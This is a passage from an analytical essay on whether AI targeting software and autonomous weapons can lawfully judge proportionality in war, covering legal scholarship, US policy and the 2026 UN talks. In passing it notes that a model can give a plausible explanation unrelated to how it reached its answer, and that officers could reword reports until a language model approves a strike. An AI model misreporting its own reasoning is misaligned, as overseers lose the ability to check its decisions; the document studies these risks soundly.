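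Taylor Woodcock, who helped build one of the computational models described earlier, makes a more basic objection, that assessing proportionality is a form of legal reasoning in which the commander works out which facts matter and how much. Software can change that reasoning even if the commander makes the final decision. A program that recommends a verdict bases it on how closely the strike resembles patterns in its training data, not on an assessment of that particular strike. Even a program that only supplies information determines beforehand what the commander will see.

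One of her examples is software that reports how many civilians are near a target. If its training data treated armed men of a certain age as fighters, the software may leave such men out of the count, even if they are farmers guarding their homes. Suppose it leaves out two of the three civilians a strike on the truck would kill. The commander then weighs one death against the shells carefully, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and approves a strike that might have been refused had the count been three. If the software can't explain its count, no one involved in the decision can find the mistake.

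Human analysts also choose what to show a commander, and they have their own prejudices. But a commander can ask an analyst why two men are missing from the list, and anyone can ask who decided that the floor-space formula should assume two people live in every 1,000 square feet. Woodcock's argument is therefore much stronger against trained models than against the older American method. She thinks commanders need only a basic understanding of how the system works and why it produced a particular result, not a full technical explanation.

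She bases her argument on the law and on how machine learning works, not on observations of commanders using it. An army could test the argument fairly cheaply by giving two groups of officers the same intelligence about a strike, adding a software forecast with a deliberate error to one group's file, and counting how many officers in that group notice the error.

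## Whether good faith requires a human decision-maker

Suppose the software passes every test. Its forecasts match what happens, irrelevant details don't change its answers, and it accepts civilian deaths only where a reasonable commander could accept them. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would still not let it decide about the ammunition truck. The Red Cross *Commentary* says that applying the rule takes good faith as well as common sense, and these opponents don't believe a program can have good faith.

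Whether good faith requires a human decision-maker depends on what good faith is. It may be a state of mind, in which the commander honestly believes that the harm is not excessive and attacks for the sake of the military advantage. Or it may be a way of deciding, in which the commander looks for the relevant information, weighs it, and doesn't use the target as a pretext for something else. An investigator can check most of that process from logs, messages and witnesses without knowing what the commander felt. If good faith is a state of mind, software without a mind can't have it, however good its answers are.

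### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make the best-known philosophical case for requiring the state of mind. One of their two objections to autonomous weapons is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules, which is close to the argument from common sense. The other, which applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake, is that killing in war is morally objectionable unless the killer acts for the right reasons. They argue that acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. Machines have no such attitudes, they say, so a machine can't kill for the right reasons.

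Purves and colleagues defend the first step with examples of two soldiers. One is a racist who goes to war because he wants to kill members of a certain group, but who attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who also follows the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war. Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They accept that an army can't keep out every sociopath, but they regard a policy of deploying large numbers of them as a different matter.

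A simpler explanation for the unease may be that we expect such people to commit a crime once nobody is watching. In the examples, we are to assume they won't, but our feelings about racists and sociopaths come from a world where some do. If the machine troubles us for the same reason, we are worried about its reliability, which the tests were supposed to address.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) points out that regular troops are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong ones is morally preferable. On this view, reasons for acting favour soldiers over machines only if the soldiers are ideal. The argument seems fair when applied to revenge and hatred, but it is less convincing if acting for no reason is itself a fault, as Purves and colleagues believe.

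Purves and colleagues accept that their view has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Suppose an improved mine could recognise children and spare them. Because the improved mine chooses whom to kill but has no reasons for its choice, it would face a serious moral objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one. Purves and colleagues answer that other considerations, such as sparing civilians, can outweigh the objection. They say the same about autonomous weapons in general. If such weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, using them could be right, all things considered. Their argument is therefore a reason not to use these weapons, but it doesn't support an absolute ban.

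A commander's reasons for an attack might stand in for the reasons a weapon lacks. Someone who fires a missile at a truck carrying shells has a reason for the attack, which is to keep the shells from reaching the guns, and nobody expects the missile to have one. A commander who sends a weapon to search the roads all night has the same reason for attacking any such truck it finds, but knows nothing about the three people who will be standing beside one of them at four in the morning. If killing them requires a reason for accepting their deaths in particular, neither the weapon nor the commander has one.

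The proportionality rule requires less than these ethical arguments do. It compares harm with advantage, whatever the commander's reasons for wanting the advantage. If the racist soldier becomes a commander and bombs the truck just before the offensive, the three deaths are no more excessive than if any other commander had ordered the strike. But if he wants the residents dead and the truck is only an excuse, he is arguably breaking a different rule, the ban on attacking civilians, which no military advantage can override. Investigators might show this from his actions, for example by finding that he ordered the strike again after the truck had left.

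For proportionality itself, the relevant state of mind is honesty. Honesty can't be sufficient, since a commander who sincerely accepts absurd harm still breaks the law. Whether it is necessary is less clear. An officer might privately think that three deaths are too many but order the strike to please a superior, when most reasonable commanders would have accepted the deaths. An objective test would probably find the attack proportionate, though few people would say the officer acted in good faith. Software couldn't go wrong in this way, because it has no private opinion to act against.

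### A careless commander and a careful one

On the same evening, another officer receives a plan to strike the truck, with a forecast of three deaths, and signs it without reading past the first line. A reasonable commander could have accepted those deaths. This officer bears the residents no ill will and honestly assumes that the plan is sound, so the officer acts in good faith if good faith is only honesty. Purves and colleagues could object that someone who never considered the residents can't have had the right reasons for accepting their deaths. If good faith is a way of deciding, the officer plainly lacks it, because the officer sought no information and weighed nothing.

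The treaty also gives grounds for criticizing the officer, who made no effort to verify the target or reduce the harm. The duty of precaution requires that effort even if the attack satisfies the proportionality rule. If the staff had taken these precautions before the plan arrived, it would be harder to say which duty the officer broke.

An army can produce many such officers by requiring a human signature on every strike and leaving no time to think. Someone who approves 200 software recommendations in a shift may be deciding in much the same way. On the second reading, therefore, a human decision-maker does not guarantee good faith, whatever the quality of the software's recommendations.

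Suppose a commander has spent weeks learning how a targeting system performs. She knows that its ratings match those of experienced officers in clear cases and that it does badly when reports conflict, so she checks that tonight's reports don't. The system rates three deaths as acceptable for the truck, and she orders the strike. She is honest and has looked for information about both the system and the target, but she hasn't weighed the deaths against the shells herself.

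If a trusted military lawyer had given her the same advice, few people would accuse her of bad faith for following it. But the lawyer would have compared these three deaths with this truckload of shells, and nobody has made that comparison here. How much that matters depends on what the system's answer is based on. If it approves only strikes that nine in ten officers would accept, she is relying on those officers' judgment of similar cases, somewhat as a doctor relies on published trials. Where officers disagree, she has no common judgment to rely on. The system's answer then depends on how its developers chose to settle the disagreement, and a commander who follows it has let them decide what is excessive, probably without knowing who they were. Good faith as a way of deciding could therefore allow her to rely on the system in clear cases but require her own judgment in close ones.

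Software also offers new ways to decide in bad faith. An officer who wants a strike approved can keep rewording the report until a language model approves it, or choose the most permissive of several models. The final answer might look reasonable on its own, so investigators would need a log of every query. Testing the program itself for pretext is easier. If it approved three civilian deaths to destroy a truck carrying shells, investigators can run it again with the truck empty. If it still approves the strike, its verdict didn't depend on stopping the shells. Nobody can rerun a commander's decision. The rerun would also be better evidence than any explanation the model wrote, because a model can give a sensible explanation that had little to do with its answer.

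### "Those who plan or decide"

Article 57(2)(a) of Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes this to mean people. States and armed groups are abstract entities, it says, so they can apply the law only through what people decide and do. In its view, people must therefore determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine process. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people have to judge whether the results are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. The ICRC adds that a technical feature, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, doesn't by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

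The treaty's wording gives more support to the claim that people owe the duty than to the claim that they can't delegate the judgment. Someone who owes a duty doesn't always have to do the work personally. An employer owes workers the correct wages but may let a payroll program calculate them. A judge couldn't let a program choose a prison sentence in the same way, because the defendant is entitled to a judge's decision, even if the program would have chosen the same sentence. The ICRC in effect treats forecasting harm as a task that can be delegated, like payroll, and judging whether the harm would be excessive as a decision that a person must make, like sentencing.

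That may well be the better reading, since the drafters left "excessive" for someone to judge and were presumably thinking of human commanders. But the next subparagraph of Article 57 gives the ICRC less support. It requires an attack to be cancelled once it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive, without specifying who must cancel it. A weapon that broke off such an attack by itself would seem to satisfy that wording.

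In 2015 lawyers debated whether the weapon or its user has to meet the legal standard. Sebastian Wuschka thought that autonomous weapons could never be entrusted with the proportionality assessment, so using them would always be illegal. Rebecca Crootof replied in Völkerrechtsblog that he was treating weapons as if they were commanders. She agreed that the machines of the time couldn't make the assessment, but in her view the law requires only that a person use the weapon lawfully, given what that person knows when deploying it.

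Crootof's example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The commander who launches one doesn't know which radars it will hit, but can judge proportionality from knowing that it will attack only radars that fit its programmed parameters, in a limited area and for a limited time. She added that a commander shouldn't authorise such a weapon without training in what it is likely to do, and generally shouldn't send one on a long unsupervised mission into unknown territory.

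Rieke Arendt, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Potsdam, answered both of them in Völkerrechtsblog. She argued that the Harpy was not autonomous in the legally relevant sense, because it attacks when it detects a radar, so input *a* always leads to output *b*. A truly autonomous weapon has a margin of appreciation, so input *a* could lead to *b*, *c* or *d*. Because that weapon decides on the attack, it makes the final proportionality assessment and must meet the standard of a reasonable commander. Arendt thought that programs could estimate the harm and that people could assign values to targets beforehand, but that nobody had found a way to quantify the weighing of one against the other. She concluded that until someone did, such a weapon could lawfully make only attacks that were unlikely to harm civilians.

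Her test doesn't quite pick out the right machines. Developers can often make a trained model give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and a crude program that tossed a coin would give different outputs without judging anything. It seems more useful to ask whether a person has already decided the kind of case the weapon faces. Somebody decided that the Harpy should attack radars, but no one has decided what a language model should do about a truck, a coffin and a stairwell full of mourners, even if the model would do the same thing every time.

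Crootof's and Arendt's positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Crootof requires the commander to determine in advance that anything the weapon might do would be proportionate. The commander can do that if the weapon applies a limit set by a person. If the weapon makes its own judgments, she has to predict them. Without excellent tests, she could meet Crootof's requirement only where civilians are unlikely to be harmed, and Arendt would confine the weapon to such places anyway.

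### When nobody made the mistake

Geoffrey Corn has compared autonomous weapons with trained soldiers. A captain who sends a platoon into a town relies on the soldiers' training and doesn't make each soldier's decision to fire. By this comparison, the captain could also rely on a weapon if testing gave as much confidence in it. Corn's account of how armies work is fair, and a well-tested weapon might be more predictable than a frightened nineteen-year-old.

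The comparison is weaker when something goes wrong. Suppose a sergeant decides that thirty civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying one truck and calls in the strike. The sergeant has broken the law, and the captain may share the blame if she knew or should have known this would happen. Now suppose a weapon that has passed every reasonable test makes the same decision, having correctly identified the truck and counted the thirty civilians. The captain had good grounds to trust it, so the reasonable commander test would probably excuse her.

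The law excuses reasonable mistakes of fact, but here nobody was wrong about the facts. Thirty people died because of a bad judgment about what is excessive, and no human made that judgment. A preset limit avoids this problem because whoever set it made the judgment and can answer for it.

The ICRC holds that people remain accountable for determining whether their attacks are lawful. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed similar wording in a United Nations draft, under which nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. This principle rules out blaming the weapon, but it doesn't show what the captain did wrong. A state could treat every decision of the weapon as the commander's own, but it would then punish people for judgments they neither made nor could have foreseen. It could also compensate the victims without finding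 anyone guilty. According to *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), Crootof has since proposed a regime of "war torts" to deal with the problem. A tort is a civil wrong, for which the usual remedy is payment.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building machines that can take some of the blame. Military robots will sometimes err, so it would be useful if they could interpret people's expressions of blame and respond properly. Responding this way might improve a robot's later decisions, but it is much less clear that it would amount to accountability for the original error, because a machine that changes its behaviour after criticism hasn't lost anything by being blamed.

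### The freedom not to attack

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli legal scholars, are willing to assume that autonomous weapons could be more precise than human-operated weapons and better at following the law. They object that such weapons would systematically use all the force the law permits. The law of war allows attacks on legitimate targets but doesn't oblige anyone to make them. A pilot who could lawfully accept three civilian deaths may still turn back on seeing a child on a balcony. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom to refrain as part of human dignity and central to keeping some humanity in warfare.

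An army could also program restraint, either by setting a limit below what the law allows, as Schmitt and Thurnher suggested, or by having the weapon hold fire whenever its camera detects a child. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that this is a policy, whereas the pilot made a choice nobody had ordered. The difference is real, but the child on the balcony would probably be safer under the policy, since another pilot might not have turned back. Pilots also act under orders, and one who refuses a lawful attack may have to explain the refusal to a superior.

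The argument is stronger when there are many attacks. If a thousand crews have permission to strike, some will call off attacks that the law would have allowed. A thousand autonomous weapons with the same permission might call off none, and more civilians would die even though each attack was still lawful. Armed forces could measure this effect by recording how often and why crews call off strikes that headquarters has approved. If crews hardly ever do so, autonomous weapons would remove less restraint than Shany and Shereshevsky fear.

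They doubt that the existing law of war clearly requires human control. They find some support for such a requirement in that law's general principles and more in human rights law, particularly the idea of human dignity. They also ask how far their argument applies to decision-support systems, where critics fear that people will defer to the machine and keep control only in name. The officer who signed between two phone calls could have refused, but he didn't really use that freedom.

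### What the United States requires

American policy is changing. The January 2026 memo that Human Rights Watch described apparently dropped the requirement of human judgment over the use of force. But a Bloomberg report from late June, published in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, describes a policy still in force under which autonomous weapons undergo reviews of whether their design preserves the role of commanders and operators. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. A presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, so the wording may have changed again since.

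The armed forces had also revised their targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes a future shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

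A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes present practice and the doctrine is partly about the future, so they could both be accurate. But moving from initiating attacks to monitoring them would change what the person does. Someone who initiates an attack has at least had an occasion to weigh the harm, while someone who watches a machine initiate one must notice a bad decision and stop it in time. If the monitor does nothing, an investigator can't easily tell whether they approved the attack or weren't paying attention.

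### What the UN experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report containing "elements" for a possible future instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said they include a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people are to exercise that control and judgment.

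The order of those words is probably deliberate. Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged governments to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and the Turkish delegation used a phrase that attaches it only to "judgment".

Human Rights Watch also listed what paragraph 36 of the draft contained at that point:

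- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on such things as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Some of this may have been changed or removed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the adoption. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

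Even the draft list leaves the dispute about delegation open. It requires that a human be able to assess compliance, but not that a human judge whether the deaths in a given strike are excessive. The ICRC could read it as confirming that people must make the legal determination. A government that wanted a weapon to weigh harm by itself, within an area and time an officer had approved, could probably read it as permission.

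Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. On these readings, the agreement on human judgment settles very little about who must make that judgment.

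The experts were more precise about which weapons they meant. One boundary of their definition is the expression "specific group of targets". Before the adoption, the chair explained that this means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon finds the targets within it, the weapon counts as autonomous. A weapon that an officer sends against three particular trucks could therefore fall outside the definition, while one that looks for any ammunition truck on the supply roads falls inside it. This is close to the distinction between judging a particular target and setting a value for a category of targets. The Harpy exchange was about a similar distinction, except that under the chair's explanation the Harpy would count as autonomous.

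### Two more years of talks

Campaigners wanted the treaty's members to turn the elements into binding law at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations, and about 100 supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan.

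Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference compromised and agreed to "develop" one, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group has two years to do this. It can also recommend the result's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.
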